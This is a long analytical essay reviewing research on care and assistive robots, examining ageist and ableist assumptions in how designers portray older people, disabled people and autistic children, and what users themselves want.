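*Between Fear and Trust* (Zafrani, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, associates later life in most cases with "inevitable physical, cognitive, and social deterioration". It adds that some 85% of people over 65 have at least one chronic condition. That figure may be right, but a chronic condition can be as mild as treated high blood pressure. A paragraph later, the thesis notes that "older adult" is a label for a very mixed group.

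Zafrani surveyed 384 people about an exercise robot called Gymmy, then had 19 older people use it at home for six weeks. They divided into "Fans", who enjoyed it, and "Skeptics", who did not and who had expressed technophobia, or fear of technology, beforehand. Zafrani concludes that bringing robots into older people's lives depends strongly on reducing technophobia. But the Skeptics may also have predicted their own reactions accurately. To its credit, the thesis follows people over several weeks and records their disappointment, but it still treats their reluctance as the thing to change.

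Other recent papers open in similar ways. *Social Robots for Meaningful Seated Activities* (2024) refers to a decline that older people usually experience "in the natural course of aging". *The Evolution of Research on Robotic Technology for Older Adults* (2025) introduces population ageing as a global challenge marked by gradual physical decline. Even *Personal Narratives in Technology Design*, which argues for using older people's stories in designing robots, starts with their growing numbers and the burden on caregivers. *Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions to Support Healthy Aging-in-Place* (2025), a review of 17 interview-based and other qualitative studies, still aims to guide the design of robots "with higher acceptance". These few examples can't show how common such language is. By contrast, *Ageism, Power, and Gaps* (2025), which appeared in a mainstream journal of social robotics,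 calls for more attention to how ageism and power relations affect the development of robots.

The broadest recent survey, *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots in caring for older people* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 248 publications from a search in early 2023 and sorted their arguments into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions. The hazards include negative images of older people. Some authors worry that robots will spread a picture of older people as dependent on care, or that toy-like designs will make adults look childish. Others see an opportunity, since a robot that treats everyone the same might avoid some of the prejudices of human carers.

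Leineweber and colleagues also write that technical work on care robots often relies on "deficit-oriented images of old age" and treats older people as a uniform group. This is weak evidence that Burema's pattern persists, because the two works they cite for the deficit images date from 2014 and 2015, and their review covers ethical debate rather than a sample of engineering papers. The review shows that the criticism has become a standard part of the ethics literature, though it doesn't count how many authors raise the problem. Nobody seems to have repeated Burema's analysis on newer papers, so it is unclear whether engineers have changed how they write.

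### The roboticists' reply

Roboticists can reasonably answer much of this criticism, because many of them build robots for people with dementia or serious frailty, and a paper about such a robot has to describe its users' difficulties. Moharana, Panduro and colleagues (2019), for instance, worked with people who care for relatives with dementia. These caregivers wanted a robot to stay in the background and encourage interaction in the early stages, but to take over some of the interaction later, when it had become emotionally draining. Ignoring the stage of dementia would have made the description less respectful and less useful.

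Burema tried to allow for this by collecting only general statements, but some of her examples aren't general. A passage on a robotic walking frame called FriWalk is explicitly about people with impaired physical and mental abilities, and the figure of 18.1 billion hours refers to dementia care. The reply holds for these cases and for much of the evidence on frailty and burden. It doesn't hold for the claims that old age is inherently difficult or that older people are easily depressed, which aren't tied to any diagnosis.

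Studies don't always recruit the kind of people their introductions describe. Most of the studies Samuel and colleagues reviewed had participants with no identified cognitive impairment. These participants may be physically frail, or may be standing in for less healthy users, so this alone doesn't prove that the descriptions are wrong. But researchers can't justify a description by citing dementia if their participants don't have it.

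The reply is even weaker on acceptance. People with dementia can dislike a robot, and they may find it harder than others to have a refusal taken seriously, so a diagnosis makes it more important to ask them. The reply doesn't address the portrayal of older people as a problem for society, because that portrayal covers everyone over 60 or 65. Researchers can justify calling their participants technologically illiterate by testing their skills, but not by citing their age.

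*Social Robots for Older Adults* (Alves-Oliveira, Petisca and colleagues, 2015) calls older people "a fragile part of society" in its introduction and says that major psychological and physical challenges "always" accompany ageing. This description contrasts with the study's own participants, 16 people whom the researchers recruited from a day centre in Lisbon because they lived independently. Their average age was nearly 79, and most lived alone.

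Their independence had limits. Some participants could not read the consent form, because of impairment or limited schooling, and some wanted help with washing their feet or opening bath taps. The researchers showed them a short film about robots, wrote "robots for older adults" in the middle of a whiteboard, and asked what they would do with one, which left little room to say they did not want a robot. The groups suggested 65 different activities, of which 24 were household and practical tasks such as cooking and ironing, 17 were basic personal care, and the rest were errands, communication and company. One person wanted a robot to read novels aloud at night. Others wanted a robot that would have its own ideas even when they disagreed with it, and the groups argued about whether a robot that prayed with them should share their religion or choose its own.

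## How robotics research describes disabled people

Papers about robots for disabled people usually describe a real difficulty. For example, a paper on robotic feeding arms has to mention that someone with a spinal cord injury may be unable to lift a fork. Research on ageing is mainly criticised for attributing the needs of some older people to all of them, and that criticism applies less here. Disabled critics more often object that researchers treat the problem as lying entirely in a person's body and choose a solution before asking anyone who would use it.

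### Technoableism and the disability dongle

Ashley Shew, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, is an amputee, is hard of hearing and has Crohn's disease. She coined "technoableism" to name a pattern she kept encountering. In *Ask Disabled People What They Want. It's Not Always Technology*, she defines it as a belief in the power of technology that treats eliminating disability as a good thing to strive for. It often appears "under the guise of empowerment", so an engineer can hold this belief while admiring disabled people and wanting to help them.

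Shew wears a prosthetic leg and likes it, but she objects to the expectation that a device will "solve" a disabled person's life. She illustrates this with a story about Jill, a friend from graduate school who used a wheelchair and had a second-hand van with a lift. On the day of a football game, someone parked in the striped space beside the van, so Jill couldn't reach the side door or unfold the lift. Her apartment complex told her to call the police, and the police told her it was a matter for the complex. Jill missed an event she had promised to help with. The lift was working, and a more advanced van wouldn't have helped.

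In the Science Friday interview *Where Technology Meets Ableism* (2023), Shew says amputees talk among themselves about blisters, sweat collecting in the liner of a prosthesis, and a leg that fits one day and not the next. She says many paralysed wheelchair users would like more research on bowel and bladder health, which gets far less attention than the robotic suits in feel-good news stories. She also says researchers tend to recruit disabled people as test subjects, after the team has already decided what the device is for. Her evidence comes from her own life, her friends and amputee groups, so it illustrates technoableism well but can't show how common it is in robotics.

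Liz Jackson, a founder of the advocacy group The Disabled List, calls some of the results "disability dongles". In *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle*, Jackson (2019) defines a disability dongle as a well-meant and elegant device that is no use to anyone, because it solves "a problem we never knew we had". Jackson explains in *Disability Dongle* that the definition satirizes design and engineering students and practitioners who prototype "innovative" answers to disability. An essay on the blog of CASTAC (2022), a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, applies the idea to Lechal, a brand of vibrating shoes for blind people. The marketing presented navigation as a problem that few had thought to tackle, but the essay argues that blind people already have the white cane, which is reliable, fairly cheap and does what they need.

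The stair-climbing wheelchair is a more debatable example. In The Daily Beast's *The tech industry's sudden interest in disabled people is hollow inspiration porn*, a disabled writer asks whether a $40,536 model would fit in a Nissan Versa. That is a fair question, but a wheelchair user who lives up a flight of stairs and whose landlord won't make changes might still want the chair. Whether a machine is a dongle depends on whether its intended users want it, which nobody can tell just by looking at it. Jackson's term is most useful as a reason to ask those users early.

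### Help that the user did not agree to

Shew and Jackson mostly criticise how devices are developed. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, also consider what a robot does in someone's home. They accept that paternalism, or overriding people for their own good, can be necessary, for instance when a patient is unconscious. Ableist paternalism rests only on the person's disability and the assumption that disabled people need helping, saving or tutoring. It takes the form of unwanted help, talking to adults as if they were children, or dismissing their decisions because they supposedly don't know what they need.

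Ghosh and colleagues prefer the term "robot-mediated paternalism" because a robot has no intentions, and the term keeps attention on the designers. It happens when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who either doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it. The user may object to the purpose or only to the method. In a poster on the same work, they give the example of a robot that promotes healthy eating. A user might reject that goal, or might welcome recipe suggestions but object when the robot physically removes the unhealthy food.

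They expect the risk to arise at three levels, each of which affects the next:

- **Structural factors.** Funders, clinicians and engineers have more power than the disabled people who will live with the robot, and may share ableist assumptions about them.
- **The design process.** At each stage, from the first idea to the robot's eventual withdrawal, people with different interests negotiate over what counts as a benefit to the user. If they see disability as a defect to remedy, the robot is more likely to be paternalistic.
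- **The interaction itself.** A robot can nudge someone without their noticing, coach them openly, or change how other people deal with them. It can also interfere physically, and a robotic wheelchair has a great deal of power to override the person sitting in it.

In their scenario, María, an older woman, has trouble with memory, vision and balance after a recent stroke. She lives alone and refuses both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. María dislikes the idea and says she can look after herself.

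If Matthew installs the robot anyway, its presence is paternalistic, and so is every alert it sends without María's consent. Even if she accepts it freely, it could behave paternalistically later. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that mother and son decide together, but they don't say what should happen if the two can't agree.

The scenario also shows how hard it is to identify ableism from the outside. Matthew has a reason other than María's disability, which is her real risk of another stroke. He may be weighing that risk carefully, or he may be dismissing judgment he would have accepted from her a year earlier. The robot would send the same alerts in either case. Ghosh and colleagues also accept that good care sometimes means overriding a person's decision, as carers of people with dementia know. Their definition therefore identifies which situations need justifying, but whether each one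 is justified has to be argued case by case. The workshop paper reports no data on how often such situations occur, and it promises a checklist for designers but does not include one.

### Robots for autistic children

Critics have examined the social robots that researchers use in therapy with autistic children more closely than any other group of care robots. In a typical session, a child works with a therapist and a small robot to practise skills such as joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person), imitation, taking turns, making eye contact or recognising emotions. Many of these programmes use Applied Behaviour Analysis, which trains specific behaviours through structured practice and reward. Researchers reason that people are complicated and unpredictable, while a robot can repeat one simple cue in the same way as often as the child needs it. They expect the child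 to then be able to use the skill with people.

Roderick (2023), in *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling*, criticizes this reasoning by examining the metaphors in the research literature. Some researchers call the robot a "social crutch". Roderick objects that a crutch helps someone while they are walking, whereas most therapy robots stand in for human company and are absent when the child talks to people elsewhere. Calling the robot a crutch assumes that skills learned with it will transfer, which researchers need to show. Others call the robot a bridge between the child's world and the social world, but they describe it as leading only one way, from a lesser world of objects to a better one of people.

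Roderick's main argument builds on a third metaphor, the robot as a simplified human. Designers give a social robot the social abilities they think its user can cope with. They make therapy robots minimally expressive because they assume that autistic children need or prefer this. The robot is therefore a model of the child as well as of the therapist, and it depicts autistic people as simplified and incomplete. Roderick borrows the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson's phrase "mimetically disabling" ("mimetic" refers to imitation) to claim that a machine built to enable children ends up portraying them as less than fully human.

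Roderick gives a good account of the published descriptions and quotes them at length, but is less convincing about effects. A language teacher who speaks slowly to beginners doesn't necessarily think they are unintelligent, and Roderick offers no evidence that therapists or parents come to see a child as robot-like after working with a robot.

Accounts of autism, including diagnostic measures, have long described autistic people in mechanical terms, with monotonous speech, jerky movements and over-logical minds. In *I, Misfit* (2021), Rua Williams, who works in disability studies, points out that the robots now offered as therapy to teach autistic people to be sociable also have monotonous voices, jerky movements and behaviour that follows fixed rules. Williams connects this stereotype with the discredited work of the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, who described the autistic self as an "empty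 fortress" in a 1967 book. Few roboticists presumably have Bettelheim in mind, but the comparison with machines explains why some autistic people find the therapy insulting even when the sessions are gentle.

### Counting the papers

Burema's analysis of research on older people gave no counts, but a review of autism research does. For *Are Robots Ready to Deliver Autism Inclusion?* (2024), Naba Rizvi, an autistic computer scientist, and her colleagues searched leading venues in robotics and human-computer interaction for papers from 2016 to 2022. They kept 142 that were about robots and named autistic people as the intended users. Three of the researchers coded each paper for the robot's intended task, who took part and what role the robot played. Rizvi's dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), describes the method in full.

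| What the review counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers on treatment or diagnosis | 122 of 142 |
| Papers using the medical model of autism | 129 (93.5%) |
| Papers without autistic people's input in the design | Nearly 90% |
| Papers without autistic people's views at any stage | 17.7% |
| Studies with no adult participants | 86% |
| Papers with wording such as "abnormal" or "typically developing" | 27 |
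| Papers with deficit-based wording | 11 |

The 93.5% may come from a mix-up between two counts, because the dissertation also gives 129 out of 138, the same percentage, for the older works that these papers cite most. Any error would matter little, since 122 papers on treatment or diagnosis already make up 86% of the sample. More importantly, Rizvi and colleagues coded any paper on treatment, diagnosis or therapy as using the medical model, so the percentage mostly reflects what the robots were for. Insulting language was much less common. One paper proposed to diagnose "abnormal social interactions", and another said that autistic people "need someone to help stop them" from behaving in stereotyped ways.

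Some researchers consulted only therapists, carers or special-education teachers. One study of how age affects learning with robots compared autistic children with non-autistic children and non-autistic adults, but included no autistic adults. UC San Diego's news article *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong* goes further than the review, stating that nearly 90% of researchers "didn't bother to ask" autistic people whether they needed the technology. The review can show only that the papers report no such input. Researchers may have consulted people informally, although it would be odd to leave that out.

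Rizvi's alternative draws on the "double empathy problem", the theory that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people come from difficulties on both sides. If so, a robot that trains only the autistic child would address half of the problem, and Rizvi suggests building some robots that teach non-autistic people how to communicate with autistic people. She also notes that human-like robots mostly acted as mentors, although earlier research found that autistic children prefer robots that don't look human, which only 13.9% of the studies used.

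### The therapists' case

Therapists can answer that these children and their families want help now, and that a child who can't take turns or ask for things has a difficulty whatever theory of autism one holds. Some autistic adults also want to develop their social skills, as Rizvi acknowledges. Consulting a four-year-old about a research design has obvious limits. (Autistic adults who went through similar therapy as children could advise instead.)

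The best recent evidence for the therapy is *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025), which reports two randomised trials. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 clinic sessions, either with a robot or with conventional treatment. Outcomes were equivalent, and the children with the robot were more engaged. In the second, 63 slightly older children had five sessions with a simpler, cheaper set-up designed for schools and homes, and outcomes were again equivalent. If a portable robot does as well as conventional therapy, more families might be able to get help.

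But equivalence doesn't show that either treatment worked. Young children develop quickly, and the researchers cautioned that neither trial had a group without therapy, according to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026). The newspaper reports that they measured engagement by smiling and eye contact. Critics dispute that eye contact is a good sign of attention in autistic people, so the robot's one clear advantage in the clinic depends partly on a disputed measure.

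Other evidence is mildly favourable. Across seven randomised trials that could be combined, robot-assisted programmes improved social functioning by about a third of a standard deviation. This is a small to moderate effect, and the margin of error runs from almost nothing to a fairly large benefit. Kewalramani and Allen (2024), in *A Scoping Review of the Use of Robotics Technologies*, found evidence of better social communication in a set of 19 studies of mixed design. In *Robots for Autism Therapy*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati (the roboticist who proposed the "social crutch") reviewed 304 studies from 2001 to 2024. They conclude that robots can draw out engagement and new social behaviour, but they are more cautious about whether the benefits last and carry over into other settings. Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues (2024), in *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots*, compared 12 recent reviews and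 gave the highest rating to one that researchers produced with autistic people.

One trial, *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), directly tested whether skills carry over. It recruited 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already used a commercial robot called Qrobot. Half of the families, chosen at random, kept the robot for eight weeks, and the others gave it up. The children who kept it became less anxious, but those who gave it up improved more in social motivation, understanding emotions, and empathy towards carers and other children.

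If a robot were a crutch or a bridge, the children who kept it should have done at least as well with people as the children who didn't. Meng and colleagues are cautious about why this didn't happen, since they didn't log how the children spent their time, and parents may have played more with children who had no robot. The sample is also small, and families knew which group they were in. Still, this is the kind of evidence needed to test Roderick's criticism of the crutch metaphor, and it supports that criticism.

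It also suggests a different justification for the robots. Lower anxiety is valuable in itself, and researchers could offer a robot to an autistic child because it is calming or fun, without having to describe the child as deficient to explain what the robot is for.

### Robots that feed, fetch and guide

Physically assistive robots fit the critics' description less well, because they are usually meant to do something for a person rather than change how the person behaves. But disabled people still have a limited part in the research. Half of the 87 papers that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed had no disabled participants. The review left out papers without a user study, so the share across the whole field is probably higher.

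Robotics studies are more likely to involve disabled people in early research than in later testing. Only 14 of the papers included formative research, which finds out what users need, and nearly all of that research involved disabled people. Most evaluations of a finished system or component used only non-disabled participants. In some, researchers simulated disability by putting blindfolds or braces on volunteers, or by having them fall on purpose to imitate an older person's fall. Nanavati and colleagues accept that simulation can be a quick first test of a machine, but warn that half an hour in a blindfold is nothing like decades of living with a visual impairment. Simulation may also lead researchers to overestimate how much help blind people need, since someone newly blindfolded is likely to be much more helpless than an experienced blind person.

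In the reviewed papers, disabled people often don't take part even in the testing, the only stage at which Shew describes them being brought in. There are practical reasons for this, such as the difficulty of recruiting enough people and getting them to a laboratory. The review suggests remote studies and long-term work with a disabled community researcher as ways around these problems. In a few of the papers, members of the research team had the disability in question.

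The choice of tasks is also uneven. Nanavati and colleagues compared the share of papers on each everyday activity with the share of people who need help with it. Research concentrates on getting around, eating and housework. Dressing, bathing and managing medicines get little attention relative to need, and no paper in the sample covered using the toilet or getting out of bed. That last gap is partly due to the review's scope, which excluded special hardware that such tasks may need. But the pattern resembles Shew's complaint about bowel and bladder research, and the neglected tasks are among the most private.

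Some disabled people do want these robots. The review opens with a statement by Tyler Schrenk, a disabled man who died in 2023. He hoped that physically assistive robots would reduce the work of family members, ease carers' burnout and perhaps one day "help a disabled person [like me] have more independence". A government strategy could include the first two hopes, but Schrenk was describing what he wanted for his own household, and he counted himself among those who would gain. Brenda Marquis also went looking for a robot herself. Shew's criticism is compatible with their interest in robots, since she quotes with approval a description of disability technologies as "tools that are useful sometimes".

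### Who controls the machine

The users in these studies and the critics largely agree that users should control the robot. People who use feeding robots want to be able to stop them at any moment, for instance with an emergency button within reach. They often want to choose each bite, and some also want to decide when the robot brings it to their mouth. Users of guide robots want to set the destination, and some want to choose which way to turn at a junction. Nanavati and colleagues argue that a robot shouldn't do something by itself just because it can.

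A robot that detects danger and stops by itself may be safer in some cases, but it makes the machine responsible for the outcome, which some users are uncomfortable with. One robot that helps people drink moves towards the user's face only while the user keeps facing it or presses on a sensor. Controlling a robot can be tiring, however, and people differ in how much control they want. Researchers who judge a feeding robot by its speed may be improving something its users don't care about, so the review recommends that they choose measures of success with disabled people.

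A stop button lets the user control a robot's movement, but not its purpose. María could have a working off switch and still not have agreed to the alerts that go to her son. Disabled people also ask who owns a robot, who pays for it and who sees its data, and a stop button doesn't determine any of these.

The difference is largest in autism therapy. A person with a feeding arm decides what to eat, while an autistic child usually has no say in whether eye contact is a skill worth learning. The child can turn away from the robot, but adults decide whether this counts as refusal or poor engagement. Rizvi recommends giving autistic people the power to make decisions about study design, without pressing them to accept clinical uses for the robots.

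## How assumptions about users are built into robots

Designers decide what a robot is for long before anyone uses it. They also decide how it looks and sounds, who tests it and what counts as success. Each decision rests on assumptions about the user. Designers seldom write these assumptions down, so sociologists have tried to infer them from the robots.

### Scripts and configured users

In her chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992), Madeleine Akrich calls the assumptions about users built into a technical object a "script". She compares the object to a film script, which sets out the actors, the setting and what the actors are supposed to do. Designers guess at future users' skills, tastes and motives, then build something that suits people who match the guess.

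Her clearest example is a solar lighting kit that a French government agency wanted to supply to poorer countries. The designers were anxious that it should never break, so they used non-standard plugs and sealed batteries to prevent tampering. They left out a separate switch because it might give people a way into the circuit. The contractor told owners not to call a local electrician. In Africa, owners couldn't adjust the wires to the size of a room or buy new lamps and batteries outside the capital. The only switch was on the lamp itself, often out of reach. Akrich concluded that the kit would tolerate "only a docile user", and she saw why the plugs mattered only after watching people live with them. The designers' clients were the donating agency and the government receiving the gift, neither of which would use the lamp. Care robots, too, are often bought by someone other than the user.

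Steve Woolgar used the phrase "configuring the user" for a similar idea. He studied usability trials, in which people try out a product while staff watch, and argued that the staff were shaping the participants as well as testing the product. Staff prompted people, praised one for reading the manual, and discussed whether participants were behaving as real users would.

Later sociologists have qualified this. Mackay, Carne and colleagues, in *Reconfiguring the user*, add that users interpret a technology for themselves, whatever its producers put into it. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams treat Woolgar's paper as a prime example of why their field should use more careful methods, and call for linked series of studies instead of snapshots. A script is only a prediction of how users will behave, so checking it means watching what they do.

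### From a lonely user to a petted robot

This example traces how the belief that older people are lonely leads to a finished robot. It is a composite rather than the history of one product, but most of its steps have real counterparts.

The assumptions begin with a picture of the user as a lonely older person living alone. Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) describes Bang Chun-ja, 78, who lives alone in a tiny apartment with a childlike talking doll that greets her when she comes home. She says she prefers it to people. The article adds that about 42% of South Korean households consist of one person. That figure covers adults of all ages, and living alone is not the same as being lonely, though it is much easier to count. This picture of the user has spread widely in South Korean policy. According to 구 (2026), in *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들* in the newspaper Segye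 Ilbo, 124 local governments now use an AI stuffed doll that went on trial in one Seoul district in 2019.

Designers then turn their picture of the user into a list of requirements. If they see the problem as loneliness at home, the robot should always be available, respond to touch or speech and need no technical skill. The list doesn't include helping the robot's owner get to a friend's house, because the designers have already assumed that she is at home alone. A wider survey of needs can guard against this. In *Integrating the perspectives of relevant stakeholders*, Horstmannshoff, Jahn and Müller (2025) used the World Health Organization's classification of functioning and disability to plan a service robot for nursing homes. The classification covers people's surroundings and social participation as well as their bodies.

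The French robot Buddy is 56 centimetres tall, with a toddler's build and face, and its maker has advertised it as a "perfect Grandma's (and Grandpa) little helper". Pet-like robots have fur and make the noises of young animals. Their appearance and voices invite people to cuddle these robots, and also suggest to visitors that the owner needs something to cuddle.

Care homes are a convenient place to recruit **test participants**. *User-Centered Design of Companion Robot Pets* recruited 65 residents, staff and relatives from five homes whose managers were willing to take part. The residents ranged from quite able to heavily dependent, which is better than testing only one type of resident. Still, people outside care homes may see the same robot quite differently. Testing only people who need no care can also mislead. In *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, people who needed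 no care rated robots far below human carers, while people who needed care did not. A team that tested only people who needed no care might wrongly drop a robot that people who needed it would have welcomed.

The last step is choosing a **measure of success**. A team might count how often people touch the robot, but a stroke may mean affection, boredom or politeness towards the researcher. In *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies of people using social robots in real homes, and their findings give several reasons to distrust such a count. In seven of the studies, carers or researchers encouraged or instructed people to interact with the robot. Five studies reported that taking part in itself affected people's behaviour, for instance by making them feel obliged. Interest generally faded as the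 novelty wore off. In seven studies, owning a real pet, now or in the past, put people off the robot.

If a robot is judged by how often people touch it, a woman who would rather stroke her dog counts as a failure of the robot, and the obvious fix is to make its fur softer. Counting touches can't show whether she was lonely in the first place, so it doesn't test the assumption of loneliness that the project started from.

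### What developers and marketers say

For *Gender and Age Stereotypes in Robotics for Eldercare*, Weßel, Ellerich-Groppe and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 German-speaking professionals about such choices by video in spring 2021: four technology developers, four marketers, two nursing scientists, and six people who worked in nursing or brought robots into care institutions. They sorted the answers into six approaches, and often found several in the same interview.

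| Approach | The interviewees' reasoning | Weßel and colleagues' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A robot is a machine, so gender and age play no role | Stereotypes get in unnoticed |
| Functional relativization | Stereotypes exist, but usefulness matters more | They can affect how useful a robot is |
| Explanation | Users stop seeing a person once someone explains the machine | This treats a normal social reaction as ignorance |
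| Neutralization | Remove the cues, such as a male or female voice | Users assign a gender anyway |
| Stereotyping | Use the cues to win acceptance | This can manipulate users and reinforce prejudice |
| Queering | Design for varied users, including those outside the usual norms | Personal settings can reproduce users' own stereotypes |

The interviewees talked far more about gender than about age, and more about the robot's character than the user's. The stereotypes they raised mostly portrayed the robot as female, caring or childlike. Some did so unintentionally. A nursing scientist said it hardly mattered whether the voice was male, as long as it inspired trust, and a care home manager wanted it to be "empathic" and "affectionate". Many people associate these qualities with women and nursing. One care worker hoped a neutral robot might help show that nursing isn't a female job.

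Assumptions about older users were less explicit. Interviewees who favoured explanation thought people saw a gender or an age in a robot because they had little experience with technology. This resembles the "technologically illiterate" older person Burema found in research papers. A marketer praised the humanoid Pepper for addressing people as "you" instead of "mister" or "miss", since this created a personal connection. If this was the informal German *du*, as the contrast suggests, the wording was meant to be gender-neutral but did not suit all ages equally, because many older Germans would expect the formal *Sie* from a stranger.

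The marketers defended stereotypes most openly. One said the company had "deliberately" taken "the childlike track", and compared the design to Hello Kitty. Another said that people are always nice to children, open with them and try to support them, and that Pepper had achieved the same effect. Two developers' support was more conditional. One would give a robot a female name if research showed it raised acceptance, and the other found stereotypes "absolutely okay" if they made people less anxious about having a robot.

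The study covers 16 people and doesn't report how many took each approach, so it can't show how common any of these views is. It does show that some stereotyping is deliberate. The marketers' reasoning also doesn't quite fit the usual picture of the user as dependent, because a childlike robot makes the older person the capable adult.

### Three robots in France and Japan

That reversal is central to a comparison by Tamaki-Welply (2026), who interviewed people involved in designing three robots and spent 69 hours observing residents use them in care facilities, 48 of those hours with the Japanese robot. She looked for a picture of older people in the machines and in the difficulties people had with them, whereas Burema looked for it in researchers' writing.

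Kompai, a French robot with walker handles and a tablet, was meant to let residents practise walking without a therapist, so its designers had in mind a user who was alone. A designer at the care company testing it said its makers had added functions without really discussing them with users, and that the robot was "not used at all". At the facility Tamaki-Welply visited, neither the exercise instructor nor the residents had made the walking function part of their day. The instructor instead used the tablet for a colouring session. One resident, Edite, coloured while another, Odyle, went on knitting, and the others watched briefly before returning to their sofas. The session was supposed to bring people together, but only one person could use the tablet at a time.

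Nao, a small French humanoid, led exercises for residents with dementia while an engineer controlled its speech and arms from the back of the room. Its script was built around a user who lacked abilities and would follow instructions. When Nao asked what day it was, one resident replied in a full sentence, and the psychologist urged the resident to repeat only the name of the day. Yves, who normally used a wheelchair, had memorised most of an obstacle course by watching others. When he set off before Nao's cue, a therapist told him to wait and listen. This looks like what Woolgar calls configuring the user, though the therapist had a clinical reason, since the exercise trained people to hold back a response.

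Lovot is a soft, warm, wheeled Japanese robot that makes baby-animal sounds and follows people around. A manager at the company that makes it called it "useless to humans" as a robot and said its purpose was to form a bond. The design assumes a user who wants companionship. Residents reached for it from their wheelchairs, picked it up and called it over during exercise classes, so the therapist sometimes had to switch it to a mode that kept it still.

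Tamaki-Welply finds that all three pictures centre on something the user lacks, whether strength, cognitive ability or company. She calls the pictures of Kompai and Nao "boundary-based", with residents on one side as receivers of care and therapists and their tools on the other. The picture of Lovot is what she calls "relational". The robot is itself helpless, so a resident who spends most of the day being looked after can do some of the looking after.

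The contrast is persuasive as a description of these robots but weaker as a comparison of France and Japan. The two therapy and mobility aids would differ from a robot pet in any country, Lovot's makers weren't aiming at older people in particular, and Tamaki-Welply notes that designs like the French ones also exist in Japan. Lovot's makers based their picture of later life partly on their own fears. One manager, imagining his own old age, hoped that something like Lovot would stimulate him once he could no longer walk.

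### Who gets asked

Asking future users early is the obvious way to correct wrong assumptions about them, but it seems to be rare. Of the 39 home studies that Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed, 27 used robots that had not been co-designed with their intended users. In seven, researchers had asked users about an existing concept before developing it. Four studies were unclear on this point, and only one robot was fully co-designed, through two workshops in which users worked with pictures and prototypes.

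In ten of the 27 studies, the robot came from what the reviewers call a technology-push approach, which starts from what engineers can build. In the other 17, it was an off-the-shelf model designed with no specific user in mind. There, the assumption about older people may have entered only when someone decided who should receive the robot. Older people were the usual choice, with participants aged 50 or over in 37 of the studies reviewed. Only one study recruited younger disabled people, who had trouble planning and organising daily tasks.

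Users who are consulted about a robot's design can still be outnumbered by professionals. *What helps, what hinders?* describes four focus groups that advised on a robot for group therapy with people with dementia. One care home resident attended each meeting, alongside at least nine professionals, including nurses, engineers, managers and an ethicist. The place meant for a relative stayed empty because of scheduling conflicts.

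Professionals are worth consulting, but they don't necessarily want the same things as the people they care for. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports on two surveys by Kyung Hee University in Seoul about "physical AI", or AI that senses its surroundings and moves. Among 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community, 32.7% wanted safety checks while they used the bathroom or bathed, 30.8% wanted help getting to the bathroom at night, and 30.8% wanted protection against the risks of cognitive decline, such as a gas tap left on. The 115 nursing home workers surveyed wanted help most with moving people, which they also rated as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100.

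The newspaper presents this as a contrast between safety and physical relief, but the data behind it are thin. With 104 respondents, the gap between the older people's first choice and the next two is two people. The settings also differed, since the older people lived in the community and the workers were in institutions. The two groups' preferences are also closer than the newspaper presents them, because the workers' most popular single item was a robot that walks beside people to stop them falling (39.1%).

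The older people's most common worry was that the robot would be hard to use (41.3%), followed by a robot touching their body (31.7%) and having fewer people come to see them (29.8%). A designer who assumes that older people are lonely would see a robot as company, but nearly a third of these respondents feared that it might lead to fewer visits.

### Does a stereotype make a robot easier to use?

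Some evidence supports the developers who asked "why not?" Weßel and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged a robot with a male voice better suited to security work and slightly preferred a female healthcare robot. In a small study, older people drew on the idea of nursing as women's work when choosing how a robot should look. In 27 of the 39 home studies, seeing the robot as a person or animal helped people accept it.

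The assumption that users are lonely is also true of some people. In eight of the home studies, having few social ties or little independence encouraged people to use the robots. In one of these studies, participants said they felt less lonely or bored because a Korean doll called Hyodol made them talk. Eight of them seemed to have lost all contact with their families. It would be unreasonable to withhold the doll from them because it fits a stereotype.

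But the same cues drive others away. In 11 of the home studies, participants thought the robot was fine for older, lonely or isolated people but not for them, since they had friends or real animals. In three, some men felt that a doll or a pet didn't suit them. Seeing the robot as a person or animal helped in 27 studies but also caused trouble in 14, often because people then expected more than it could do. According to *Stereotyping the user*, stereotypes in a robot's design can also lower acceptance among the people it is meant for. These counts of studies that mention a factor don't measure how strong its effect is, but they hardly support one cute design for everyone over 65.

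Acceptance is also a low bar, because people may be nice to a robot that looks like a child without finding it useful. Usefulness was the factor that most often encouraged use, appearing in 36 of the 39 studies. The most common obstacle, found in 23, was poor performance, such as failed speech recognition or lost connections. A charming face doesn't make a robot more useful or reliable. It may persuade people to let the robot into their homes, but if they would otherwise have refused, Weßel and colleagues' worry about manipulation applies.

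Some design choices that sound like stereotyping are good practice. In four of the home studies, people with hearing, sight or cognitive impairments struggled with quiet or machine-like speech, or with menus that took several steps. Clearer speech and simpler controls would have helped them and offended few others. The designers of those robots had paid too little attention to impairment, even though older people's frailty is so often the reason given for building robots.

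Adjustable robots don't have to be designed around one type of user. In the focus groups for *Robots for Elderly Care*, older people and caregivers both asked for a robot with only the functions its user needs switched on. Equipment for disabled people offers some precedent. Tamaki-Welply notes that wheelchair designers often assume that users will differ in small ways, and she cites a study of a feeding robot in a Scandinavian facility where disabled residents could choose between the robot and a member of staff. They needed as much help as before, but could decide whom or what to rely on.

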